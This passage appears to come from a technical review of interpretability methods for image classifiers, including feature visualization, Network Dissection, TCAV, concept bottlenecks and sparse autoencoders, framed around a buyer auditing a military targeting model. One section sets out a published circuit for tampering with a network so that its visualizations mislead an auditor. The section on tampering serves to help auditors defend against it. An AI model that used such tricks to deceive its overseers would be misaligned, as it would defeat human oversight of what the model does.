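and convert the difference between the Δ values of the two photographs into a probability of choosing correctly. The unit's score is the average over 20 such questions. It had a correlation of 0.80 with the human results for individual units, where random variation in the human answers limits any score to about 0.82. To check that the score could predict new results, they picked the units with the highest and lowest scores in two networks and tested them on 236 people. The people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones.

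One study scored the interpretability of more than 70 million units in 835 models and found that more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) offers related automatic measures, including how clear a unit's common theme is and how many distinct themes it has, and compares them with human judgement in user studies. Such scores help a reviewer find units that pictures won't explain, but they don't test whether an explanation is right. A unit that responds to dirt would score well if its top images all show dirt, even if the developer has named it "tank".

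### Networks altered to show the wrong picture

The pictures so far came from networks that nobody had altered to mislead viewers. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed how someone with access to the weights can make such pictures misleading. They built a unit that responds to feathers in real photographs but whose feature visualization shows a doughnut.

The trick takes six units. F is an existing unit that responds to feathers, and D is one that responds to doughnuts. E is a small added classifier that outputs 1 for a real photograph and 0 for an image produced by feature visualization. It has an easy job, because a visualization starts as noise and never comes to look like a photograph. In simplified form, with k a very large number, the other three units compute:

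B = max(0, D − k·E)

C = max(0, F − k·(1 − E))

A = B + C

On a photograph, E is 1, which makes B 0 and C equal to F, so unit A responds to feathers. On a synthetic image, E is 0, which makes C 0 and A equal to D. Optimizing an image to activate A therefore produces a picture of a doughnut, even though A responds to feathers in photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues added this circuit to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1 and shuffled the visualizations among the units. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent, so an ordinary performance test would hardly reveal the change. In another version, they made a visualization show the Mona Lisa.

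A second method doesn't need the classifier. Visualizations usually drive a unit's activation far above anything real photographs produce, so the researchers added a term to each unit that stays at zero until that happens. After they did this to one layer of a ResNet-50, all 512 units in the layer had nearly identical visualizations, and the model's accuracy didn't change.

Visualizations may mislead even when nobody has tampered with the network. Geirhos and colleagues studied visualizations of units in the last layer of an unaltered Inception-V1, where each unit stands for one class, so what it should respond to is known. They ran the visualization for a class such as "cat" through the network and compared its activations in every earlier layer with those from real cat photographs. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as photographs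 of different classes. The score was near 0 for roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

This check covers only one visualization method and only the last layer's units. One might also expect a synthetic image to differ from a photograph in fine texture. The mismatch in the middle layers is more worrying, because units there supposedly respond to parts of objects.

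### What the theorems exclude

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from these pictures alone. Suppose a reviewer has the exact images that produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, along with the two activation values, which is the best result feature visualization could deliver. If she always predicts that a new image's activation will be halfway between those values, her error is at most half the range. No method of interpreting the pictures can guarantee a smaller error, because for any method and any unit, there is another possible unit with exactly the same pictures for which the method is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

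An input with a single pixel of brightness x, from 0 for black to 1 for white, shows why. One unit outputs x and another outputs x to the power of 10. Both have their lowest activation on black and their highest on white, so their pictures are identical. But at x = 0.8 the first unit outputs 0.8 and the second about 0.11. Geirhos and colleagues prove in a second theorem that the reviewer can't even tell from the pictures whether a unit's activation on a given input is nearer the top or the bottom of its range.

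The result holds for neural networks in general, including trained ones. The pictures are enough if the reviewer already knows that the unit's output is constant or is a straight-line function of a single number. If she knows only that the activation can change very slowly at most as the image changes, she can use the pictures to judge whether an activation is nearer the top or bottom of its range. Reviewers will not know any of this about an ordinary targeting model.

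The theorems rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that the pictures are useless on the networks people train, and the 82 per cent accuracy in the easy test is evidence that they aren't. The theorems also don't apply to a reviewer who has measured the unit's activation across its whole range on thousands of images, because she has much more information than two pictures and two numbers.

### When the contractor supplies both model and pictures

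Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization is not a reliable tool for an auditor who didn't train the model. Their example is a startup that wants to hide part of its model's behaviour from a regulator, though they don't know whether that will ever be realistic. They recommend using visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it. A defence buyer could also be misled without any tampering, if a contractor tries many units and settings and shows only the images that look like turrets.

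Human tests suggest that real photographs are the better choice, but Geirhos and colleagues cite work in which researchers manipulated top-activating images as well. The buyer's best protection is to get the model's weights and find the top-activating images herself, from a set the contractor has never had. If she also uses feature visualization, she should vary the settings and the starting noise, because the published attacks assume that the auditor's method is fixed in advance.

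A buyer with the weights can also list every part of the network and investigate what each one is for. A small classifier that takes in the raw image and feeds into late layers, as E does, should be easy to notice. Terms that stay at zero on all ordinary images are harder to spot, because they may look like units that training left unused. A buyer without the weights can't check that the pictures come from the model, so she should treat them as part of the contractor's documentation.

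### Labels from language models and agents

Even when pictures accurately show what units respond to, there are too many to inspect by hand, so researchers have automated the task of describing them in words. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reviews the methods. The earliest, Network Dissection, relies on images that people have already labelled with concepts. MILAN trains a small network to describe a unit's top-activating images, and Describe-and-Dissect does the same with existing language models. Linear Explanations describes a polysemantic unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat.

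Work in 2026 has extended this to newer models and added evidence beyond the top-activating images. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to write and revise labels for units in vision transformers over several rounds, with no training of its own. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives a vision-language model contrasting examples as well as the strongly activating ones. It covers ResNet channels and sparse autoencoder features, and includes a case study on skin lesions that used a vision-language model built for skin images. A reviewer of radar imagery would probably need a specialised model too.

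Agents go further and run experiments. OpenMAIA, which *AnyBottle* (2026) uses to label units, starts from the top-activating images, forms and tests hypotheses, and then writes a description and a short label. In principle this is much better than captioning nine photographs, because the agent can test an image that should contradict its hypothesis. But in a run on a local model, the top images were too large for the agent's final reasoning step, so it worked from another model's written summary of four of them. An agent that hasn't finished after 25 rounds is told to give its best label anyway, so a unit can get a confident label even when the experiments were inconclusive.

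Such labels have no standard error rate because nobody has the correct answer for a hidden unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel say that the field has no clear gold standard for interpretability. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also cite work that found problems with the correctness of explanations one language model wrote for units in another. A reviewer can still measure one label's errors on her own images, for which she needs two numbers.

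Suppose the label is "turret" and the test set has 10,000 images, 500 of them with turrets. The unit is strongly active on 300 images, and 240 of those contain a turret. The label is then wrong for 20 per cent of the strong activations, and the unit misses 260 of the 500 turrets, or 52 per cent. The nine images that activate the unit most could still all show turrets, and a language model shown only those would have no evidence against the label.

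### Which of the four claims the pictures support

Pictures of what a unit responds to can help show that a model has a feature. The photographs that activate a unit most are decent evidence that it responds to turrets if they come from the reviewer's own images and are checked against photographs from the middle of the unit's range and against pairs that differ only in the turret. Feature visualizations and labels from a language model add hypotheses to test. Failing to find a turret unit doesn't show that the model lacks a turret feature, because the feature may be a direction across many units.

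They don't support dependence, because none of these methods changes the unit and measures the effect on the tank score. A unit with perfect turret pictures could have no effect on any decision, like the invented model's camouflage feature. They support exclusivity even less, since nine pictures for one unit contain no information about the other units. They don't support transfer either, because the photographs come from the developer's dataset, and people predicted activations badly even on images from that dataset when the activations were slightly less extreme.

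The pictures are more useful for finding faults. If a unit's top images all show churned-up dirt, with or without a vehicle, the reviewer has a specific shortcut to test for after only one pass through the data.

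## Testing for concepts that people name

A reviewer who suspects that a model responds to churned-up dirt, or who doubts a developer's claim about turrets, can start with the concept instead of a unit, collecting images that show it and looking for it inside the network. Network Dissection compares single units with image regions that people have labelled. TCAV tests whether a class score rises when the activations move in a direction that represents the concept. Concept bottleneck models are trained to predict named concepts before they predict the label.

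### Matching units to labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a dataset called Broden, which combines images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and their parts. They then scored each unit of a convolutional network on how well it locates each concept:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at every grid position.
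2. Find the value that only 0.5 per cent of those activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the image and keep the pixels above that value. These pixels are the unit's mask.
4. Compare the mask with the region labelled as the concept.

The comparison uses a ratio called intersection over union, with pixels added up over the whole dataset:

IoU = pixels in both the mask and the region ÷ pixels in at least one of them

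A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the ratio exceeds 0.04, and if several concepts pass, it gets the label of the one with the highest ratio. This threshold is low. If wheels cover 3,000 pixels of a dataset and a unit's mask covers 1,000, the unit passes once 154 of its pixels fall on wheels, so about 85 per cent of its strongest activations can lie elsewhere.

To check the labels, the researchers showed people the image patches that most activated each unit of AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier. In the last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 units had a meaning that people could agree on. For those units, raters accepted 71 per cent of the method's labels, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by humans. Roughly 138 units, a little over half the layer, therefore had an acceptable automatic label. In the first layer, raters accepted only 37 per cent of the method's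 labels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) breaks down the last layer's results by type. Acceptance was highest for scene labels, at 86 per cent, and lowest for texture labels, at 39 per cent. Raters accepted 75 per cent of the labels for object parts, the category a gun barrel would belong to, but there were only 16 such units.

The result closest to a military one comes from a later study, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), which examined VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 93 different concepts: 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit responded to aircraft, although the training labels included airfields and hangars but no aeroplanes.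 Its overlap with aircraft was only 9 per cent, but when the researchers used it to detect aircraft in ImageNet photographs that the network had never seen, it reached 85.6 per cent balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on aircraft and on everything else. This is good evidence that the concept of aircraft is present in the network, but an average error rate of about one in seven would be unacceptable in a weapon.

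A unit's label can change when the method or the network changes. When Zhou and colleagues loosened the 0.5 per cent cutoff, a unit that had matched horses and another that had matched paintings were both labelled as detectors of the colour brown. Labels from the strict cutoff therefore apply to the top of a unit's activation range, and people are poor at predicting from pictures what a unit does below that.

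Further training also changes the concepts that units respond to. Developers often start with a network trained on everyday photographs and continue training it on their own images. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object classifier on scenes, only 139 of 256 units kept their concept, and one switched from white dogs to waterfalls. A contractor's list of labelled units is therefore of little use if it was made before the last round of training.

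Accuracy also doesn't depend on having units with clear labels. The 2017 study applied a random rotation to the last layer's activations, which loses no information because the next step can undo it. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 per cent. Two targeting models can therefore make identical decisions even if only one of them has a unit that matches turrets.

### From a matching unit to a decision

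Matching a unit to a named concept shows that the concept is present in the network, but not that the network depends on it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites an earlier finding that removing units selective for one class lowers a network's overall accuracy no more than removing other units.

Overall accuracy may be the wrong measure, though. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues set the VGG-16 units to zero one at a time and measured how well the network could still tell each scene class from all the others, a task on which guessing scores 50 per cent. For "ski resort", the four units that mattered most had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing these four lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5 per cent, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 per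 cent. When they kept those 20 units and set the other 492 to zero, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7 per cent. The other classes showed the same pattern on average.

These 20 units were nearly necessary and nearly sufficient for one class. For a targeting model, the method is most useful if the reviewer first ranks the units by how much removing them impairs the model's recognition of tanks, and only then reads their labels. It makes sense for a snow unit to rank high for ski resorts, but one that ranked high for tanks would be a shortcut. The reviewer doesn't need to suspect snow in advance, although the labelled images must include it.

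The labelled images are a weak point. In 2020 the researchers replaced human labels with a segmentation model, a network that marks which pixels belong to which object. The model's average overlap with the correct regions was 23.4 per cent for objects and 28.8 per cent for parts. It recognised everyday things, so a reviewer of drone footage would have to label turrets and gun barrels herself.

### Testing a class against a concept

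TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, drops the assumption that a concept belongs to one unit. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, represent it as a direction across all the units of a layer. To test whether "tank" is sensitive to gun barrels, a reviewer would take these steps:

1. Collect images that show gun barrels, and a set of random images. Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30 images of a concept.
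2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one chosen layer.
3. Train a linear separator, a flat boundary with the barrel images on one side and the random ones on the other.
4. Take the arrow perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the barrel side. This is the concept vector, *v*.
5. For each tank image, calculate whether the tank logit would rise if the activations moved slightly along *v*.

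The quantity in step 5 is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) stands for the layer's activations on image x, h is the rest of the network up to the tank logit, and ∇h lists how fast the logit changes with each activation. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The TCAV score is the share of tank images for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose the layer has only two units and the barrel vector is (0.8, 0.6). As a control, the reviewer trains a separator between two sets of random images and gets the vector (0.6, −0.8).

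| Tank image | ∇h | S for barrel | S for random concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| 4 | (−2, 1) | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The barrel scores 4 out of 5, or 0.8, and the meaningless concept scores 0.6. With so few images, the difference could easily be luck. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5:

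t = (average score − 0.5) ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √runs)

If ten runs for the barrel average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, t is about 19. If ten runs for the random concept average 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.15, t is about 0.8. At the 5 per cent level, with the correction that Kim and colleagues apply, t must exceed about 2.7, so the barrel passes and the random concept fails. In their experiments, this test removed a false result in which "dotted" appeared to matter for zebras.

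A concept can pass the test without being important. With 500 runs and the same spread of 0.15, an average score of 0.52 would pass. The runs also reuse the same barrel photographs, so they can't show whether other photographs would have given a different vector. The score uses only the sign of each derivative, so image 2, with a derivative of 0.2, counts as much as image 1, with 2.2. At the last layer of a network like ResNet-50, the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so ∇h is the same for every image and the score can only be 0 or 1.

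Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks for which they roughly knew which cue mattered more, the image or a caption. They trained four networks on photographs with captions such as "cab" written on them, varying how often the captions were wrong. To see which networks relied on the captions, they measured accuracy on pictures without them. The TCAV scores agreed closely with the results. Fifty people who looked at heat maps from the same networks identified the more important cue 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

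The method has also explained real errors. A model that graded diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale often rated mild cases as moderate. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a high score to a kind of lesion that doctors associate with a more severe grade. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would want the model to give that lesion less weight.

### How a concept score can mislead

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied how TCAV goes wrong. They used photographs, skin images and artificial pictures of coloured shapes in which they controlled how the concepts related to the classes.

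A concept's apparent effect on a class can depend on the layer tested. In the artificial pictures, the concept "cross" appeared to favour the class "solid red squares" at one layer and to count against it at the next. The network clearly represented shape at both layers, since the separators identified it with over 93 per cent accuracy. In a ResNet-50, stripes seemed to raise the scores for tiger and leopard at a late layer but to have no influence at earlier ones. Complete disagreement between layers was rare, at 2.1 per cent of the class-and-concept pairs tested on ImageNet. But for 14 per cent of the pairs, at least a quarter of the layers showed the opposite direction of effect from the rest.

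The researchers also proved that vectors in two layers can have identical effects only if the computation between the layers has a very particular form, which is unlikely in trained networks. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) also finds that vectors from different layers point in different directions, with the largest mismatch in the middle of the network it studied. A developer who reports results from a single layer may have chosen the layer with the best result.

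The choice of example images can matter just as much. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and tested it for the signs that dermatologists use. The separators were right only 50 to 65 per cent of the time when the contrast set was random skin images, and 60 to 75 per cent when it was images that a dermatologist had marked as lacking the sign. Separators for possible shortcuts, such as a ruler in the photograph, reached 80 to 90 per cent. For a gun barrel, random images would be a poor contrast because most contain no vehicle, so the vector would partly represent "vehicle". A better contrast would be the same vehicles with the barrel hidden or removed.

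Even good examples may not separate concepts that occur together in training. In one version of the artificial pictures, only triangles were red. The class "striped triangles" didn't depend on colour, yet red got a high TCAV score for it. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't use red and that the TCAV score was misleading. Their evidence shows only that the network doesn't need red, which might still add to the network's own score for the class. The invented tank model also labels every tank correctly, even though its largest weight is on snow. Pictures of striped red squares would have helped settle the question, but the dataset had none.

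In the invented model, entanglement can also make a concept that the network doesn't use seem decisive. The camouflage feature has a weight of 0. Suppose every photograph the reviewer collects for "camouflage" shows a tank in snow. The separator might then give equal weight to turret, tracks, snow and camouflage, making *v* (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The derivative is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.5, which is positive on every image. Camouflage therefore gets a perfect score of 1.0, even though removing it from the network would not change the output.

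A concept vector can also encode where a concept appears in an image. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise striped triangles on the left of a picture. Vectors made from examples on the left scored high, while those from examples on the right often scored no better than random ones. A reviewer could use this to test whether a detector is sensitive to a barrel only when the vehicle is near the centre of the frame.

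The researchers recommend testing several layers, comparing the vectors of related concepts, and checking which parts of the image each vector covers. These precautions catch many errors, but a TCAV score would still describe only the effect of a small hypothetical change to the activations. To show that gun barrels in images affect the model's decisions, the reviewer has to hide some barrels and see whether the labels change.

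### Making the network name its reasons

Koh and colleagues tried to avoid such detective work by changing the network. A concept bottleneck model, as Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it, computes

label = f(g(x))

where g turns the image x into one score per named concept and f computes the label from those scores alone. For a targeting model, g might produce scores for "turret", "tracks" and "gun barrel", and f might be a weighted sum. Because no other path leads from the image to the label, this design seems to guarantee exclusivity, which none of the methods applied to finished networks can do.

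The developer can train the two steps in different ways. In an independent bottleneck, f learns from the correct concept values. In a sequential bottleneck, f learns from the scores that the trained g produces. In a joint bottleneck, both steps learn together, and a setting determines how much concept errors count relative to label errors.

Koh and colleagues tested all these versions on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. They also built a harder dataset in which each species had its own kind of background during training and a different kind in the test:

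| Model | Error on ordinary bird photos | Error after backgrounds changed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 48.2% |

Using named concepts lowered accuracy on birds by about 2 to 7 percentage points. On knee x-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use to grade arthritis, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the standard one. The loss is probably small where experts already use a list of concepts to make the judgement. Military recognition manuals describe vehicles by their parts, so the loss may also be small for close-up photographs of vehicles, but a tank that covers twelve pixels has no visible parts to name.

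The bottleneck models were much less sensitive to the change of background, but they still misclassified about half the birds. Koh and colleagues attribute this advantage to many species sharing each concept, so that black wings appeared in training against many backgrounds. A targeting model has few classes. If only tanks have turrets and all the tanks in training stand on dirt, turrets always appear with dirt and the advantage disappears.

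An operator can also correct a concept score and see whether the label changes. On the x-rays, correcting two predicted concepts reduced the average error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 3. With a weapon, an operator could mark the gun barrel as absent and see whether the model still labels the object a tank. This would show at least how the label depends on the model's own concept scores.

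However, a high score for a concept may not mean that the network detected it in the image. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept values, so a crow counts as black-winged even in a photograph that hides its wings. A network trained this way can score well by recognising the crow and inferring the wings. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) applied heat-map-style methods to bottleneck models and found that the learned concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the image. If a developer labels concepts by vehicle type, a model could give "gun barrel" a score of 0.97 for a tank whose barrel is behind a wall.

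### What leaks through the bottleneck

The guarantee of exclusivity fails mainly because a concept score is a number, which can encode more than whether the concept is present. Researchers call this extra information "leakage". Suppose a model has only one concept, "tracks", and must tell tanks from tracked tractors, in equal numbers. Both have tracks, so a model that used only the presence of tracks would be right half the time. But suppose 90 per cent of the tanks and 10 per cent of the tractors stand in snow. The first step can learn to output 0.95 for tracks in snow and 0.85 for tracks on bare ground, and the second step can learn to label anything above 0.9 a tank, which raises accuracy to 90 per cent. An operator who reads the scores sees a high score for tracks in every case and no mention of snow.

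*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) turns this into a measure:

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy possible with the true concepts, 0)

In the example, Λ is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. A positive value shows that something besides the concepts is reaching the label. A value of zero doesn't rule out leakage, because a model may leak information and still fall short of the best possible accuracy for other reasons. Another check is to replace the predicted concept scores with the correct values. If the model gets worse, its second step was using something other than the concepts. Koh and colleagues saw this in a joint model trained with too little emphasis on concepts.

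Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in the example, and so would training the second step only on correct concept values. Neither repair reaches the first step, which might still infer "turret" from the dirt under the vehicle. Research since 2025 has looked for ways to limit leakage without losing too much accuracy:

- *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) starts from the fact that ordinary training requires each unit to predict its concept but doesn't stop the unit from encoding other things. Its Minimal CBMs add the reverse requirement, that the concept should predict the unit's value.
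- *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* restricts which concepts may influence each other and which may influence each label, and reports less leakage as a result.
- *Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges the concepts in a tree, so that each decision along the way uses only a few of them.

Many recent bottleneck models avoid labelling concepts by hand, which *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) lists as one of the main limitations of the approach. They instead score each image against concept words with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. *Concept Flow Models* also contains a proof about classes that a linear separator can already tell apart using the image's activations. If the bottleneck has roughly as many concepts as each image has activation values, even random concepts with no meaning will very probably preserve the separation. So a contractor's model could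 have several hundred concept words and excellent accuracy even if the words don't describe what the model uses. The tree raises the number of random concepts needed, but doesn't remove the problem.

A model's concepts may explain little about its decisions even when its leakage score is low, so a buyer can't simply ask for a low score. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on how much more each predicted concept reveals about the label than the concept's true value does. A plain bottleneck scored 0.052, and two more elaborate designs scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth design scored 0.002, the lowest, although its concepts explain its decisions least. It scored this low only because it predicts the label directly from the image, so its concepts don't need to carry extra information. These figures come from a single training run.

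*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that preventing information from bypassing the concepts can substantially reduce a model's task performance, particularly where the concept list is incomplete, so some leakage may be necessary for accuracy. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) offers a test that a defence buyer could copy. The test adds irrelevant concepts that contain leaked information to the list and counts how many of them the model selects. The paper's image sets include some taken from above, which are closer to what a drone sees than bird photographs are.

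### The question nobody asked

All these methods can find only the concepts on somebody's list, and better training or statistics won't remove that limit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that units may respond to things outside Broden's 1,197 entries, including things that are hard to name, such as the corner of a room. A reviewer who runs TCAV on the invented model for turrets, tracks and gun barrels could get high scores for all three and never learn about snow. Because the scores don't add up to a total, they wouldn't show her that a concept was missing. Methods that extract features without naming them first are partly an attempt to get around this limit.

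Concept tests can answer a specific question, which neither a set of pictures nor a heat map does. A reviewer who wants to know whether churned-up dirt raises the tank score can photograph churned-up dirt without vehicles, use undisturbed ground from the same places as the contrast, and compare the concept's score at several layers with scores for random concepts. She needs the model's weights and perhaps a hundred photographs, but no retraining. If dirt scores high at most layers, she can paste the same tank onto dirt and onto asphalt and measure the difference in the tank logit. A consistent difference is enough reason to reject the model or send it back.

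A low score for dirt would reassure her less, because the separator may have learned the concept badly or she may have picked the wrong layers. She also has to account for the number of tests she runs. Testing forty concepts at four layers takes 160 tests, and if the model uses none of the forty, about eight will still come out positive by chance at the 5 per cent level.

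## Splitting activations into sparse features

Unlike a concept test, a sparse autoencoder produces its own list of features. It is a small network, trained on the activations of a finished vision model, that represents each set of activations as a few active features out of thousands it has learned. A reviewer names each feature afterwards by looking at the images that activate it, so the list may include churned-up dirt even if nobody thought to look for it.

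### How the autoencoder works

Take one position in the last grid of a convolutional network, or one patch in a vision transformer, and write its activations as a list of numbers x. There might be 768 of them. The autoencoder processes the list in two steps, and training adds a third:

1. The encoder subtracts the average activations b, multiplies the result by a grid of weights, adds a constant for each feature and sets negative totals to zero: z = max(0, W_enc(x − b) + c). The code z has many more entries than x, perhaps 8,192, which is why researchers call it overcomplete.
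2. The decoder rebuilds the activations from the code: x̂ = W_dec z + b. Each feature has its own column in W_dec, which is a direction across the 768 units. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's value and adds them up.
3. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σz

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

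Without the sparsity penalty, an autoencoder could copy any 768 numbers exactly by using 1,536 features, one for the positive part of each number and one for the negative part. Each feature would then stand for a single unit and be just as polysemantic as that unit.

The penalty shrinks the values of strong patterns and removes faint ones. Suppose an activation contains a single pattern of strength 1 and λ is 0.2. A value of 1 gives a loss of 0.20, while a value of 0.9 gives the minimum loss, 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, so training settles on 0.9. A pattern of strength 0.1 or less gets a value of zero, so a half-hidden turret could affect the model's activations but be absent from the code. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values, which avoids the shrinking but still discards faint patterns.

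A short code can also be the wrong one. In the toy network that stored five features in two dimensions, like the corners of a pentagon, the directions for A and C add up to 0.62 times the direction for B. When A and C are both present, an autoencoder can represent the activations as A and C at 1 each, or as B alone at 0.62. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty applies to a total of 2 in the first case and 0.62 in the second, so the loss is lower for B, which isn't in the image. Such interference is weaker in real networks, but the loss still favours short descriptions, whether or not they match the features that the model uses.

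### Choosing the layer, the size and the penalty

Before training, a developer has to choose which layer to take activations from, how many features to use and how much data to train on. For *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) took activations from the eleventh of twelve layers in two vision transformers. They used 24,576 features, 32 times the 768 activations per patch, and trained on 100 million patches. After every update they rescaled each decoder direction to length one. Otherwise training could halve the sparsity penalty by halving every feature value and doubling every direction, without making the code any sparser.

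They tried several penalties and learning rates and chose the settings by looking at the resulting features. That is a reasonable way to find interesting features, but a reviewer can't count the features' tidy appearance as evidence that the model works this way, because they chose the settings to produce it. The choice of layer also matters, because an autoencoder describes the model's state at one layer. A transcoder, a closely related method, learns to imitate a step of the computation instead.

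### Eight features of an aircraft classifier

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) is the example closest to a targeting model. It trained an autoencoder on a classifier of aircraft photographs. The paper is a single-author preprint from June 2026 that grew out of a bachelor's project at Jain University in Bangalore. Its experiments are small, but they include a test on the image and a test on the features, which gave conflicting results.

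The classifier was a ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network that Sharma trained further on a public set of 10,000 photographs cropped to the aircraft. It sorted the test images into 70 families, such as Boeing 737 or Dash 8, with 92.2 per cent accuracy. Its final stage has 768 channels at each of 49 positions (7 by 7), so each image gives 49 lists of 768 activations. The 8,000 training images gave about 392,000 lists, far fewer than the 100 million that Stevens and colleagues used. The autoencoder converted each list into 8,192 features.

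The autoencoder reproduced 99.78 per cent of the variation in the activations on the test images (an explained variance of 0.9978). But Sharma doesn't report how many features were active in each patch, so readers can't tell whether the code is sparse. It may not be. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained autoencoders of the same basic type on three vision models, and about half of all the features were active at once.

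For each feature, Sharma collected the 50 test patches that activated it most. He ranked the features by their average activation on those patches, inspected the top 100 and picked eight that looked meaningful and differed from one another. The table shows what the eight looked like and their results in the two tests. The third column gives the share of predictions that changed when he blurred a three-by-three square of positions around the marked patch. The last column gives the fall in the correct class's logit when he silenced the feature everywhere in the image.

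| Main pattern | Most common family in the top 50 patches | Labels changed by blurring | Logit drop from silencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flap track fairings (pods under the wing) | A330, 36% | 54% | 0.012 |
| Cockpits of old warplanes | DHC-1, 78% | 38% | 0.081 |
| Rear landing gear | Boeing 737, 100% | 4% | 0.073 |
| Rear landing gear strut and nearby areas | Dash 8, 100% | 24% | 0.151 |
| Windows of business jets | Gulfstream, 90% | 16% | 0.038 |
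| Struts between biplane wings | DH-82, 98% | 6% | 0.121 |
| Areas around wing and engines | Boeing 747, 100% | 22% | 0.237 |
| Windows of airliners | Boeing 737, 78% | 12% | 0.074 |

None of the eight features is pure. The landing gear feature for the 737 also activates on engines, and the one for flap track fairings also activates on parts of the fuselage. For three of the eight, the top patches all come from one aircraft family. The third feature could therefore be called "rear landing gear", but "Boeing 737, seen from below" might fit the same 50 patches. Features that represent whole classes would be unsurprising in this layer, since it is the last one before classification. To tell which name fits better, a reviewer would need pictures of other aircraft with similar landing gear.

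### Why blurring and silencing disagree

Blurring the three-by-three square marked by a feature changed 88 of 400 predictions (22.0 per cent), while blurring a random square in the same image changed 18 (4.5 per cent). The correct class's logit fell by 4.5 points for the marked squares and 1.1 for the random ones. Silencing a feature at all 49 positions changed no predictions and lowered the logit by 0.098 on average, about a forty-sixth as much as blurring the marked squares. The two tests also ranked the features differently. Blurring had its largest effect on the patches marked by the flap track feature, but silencing that feature had the smallest effect of the eight.

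The main reason is that the tests remove very different amounts. A blurred square covers nine of the 49 positions, and the blur can alter every channel at each of them, and therefore any of the 8,192 features. Silencing removes one feature and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose a 737 leads the next class by 5 points because fifty features each add 0.1. Silencing one of them reduces the lead to 4.9, while blurring a region that supplies most of them can erase it. Sharma gives a similar explanation, that the evidence for a class is spread over many features and positions.

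The autoencoder may also have divided one pattern among several features. For example, with 8,192 features available, it may have learned five slightly different landing gear features, so silencing one would leave the other four. Sharma proposes silencing groups of related features in future work, which would test this.

Compensation by later parts of the network, which misled researchers studying GPT-2 small, can't explain much here. After this layer, the classifier only averages the 49 positions, rescales the result and computes a weighted sum for each class, so almost nothing remains that could compensate for a silenced feature.

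The controls in both tests make the features look somewhat better than they are. In the blurring test, some of the random squares probably fell on sky, because a box drawn around an aircraft also contains sky, and blurring sky should matter less than blurring any part of the aircraft. A fairer control would blur a different part of the same aircraft. The silencing test used a randomly chosen feature as its control. If the code is sparse, most features are inactive on any given image, and silencing an inactive feature changes nothing. The random feature should be chosen from those active in the image.

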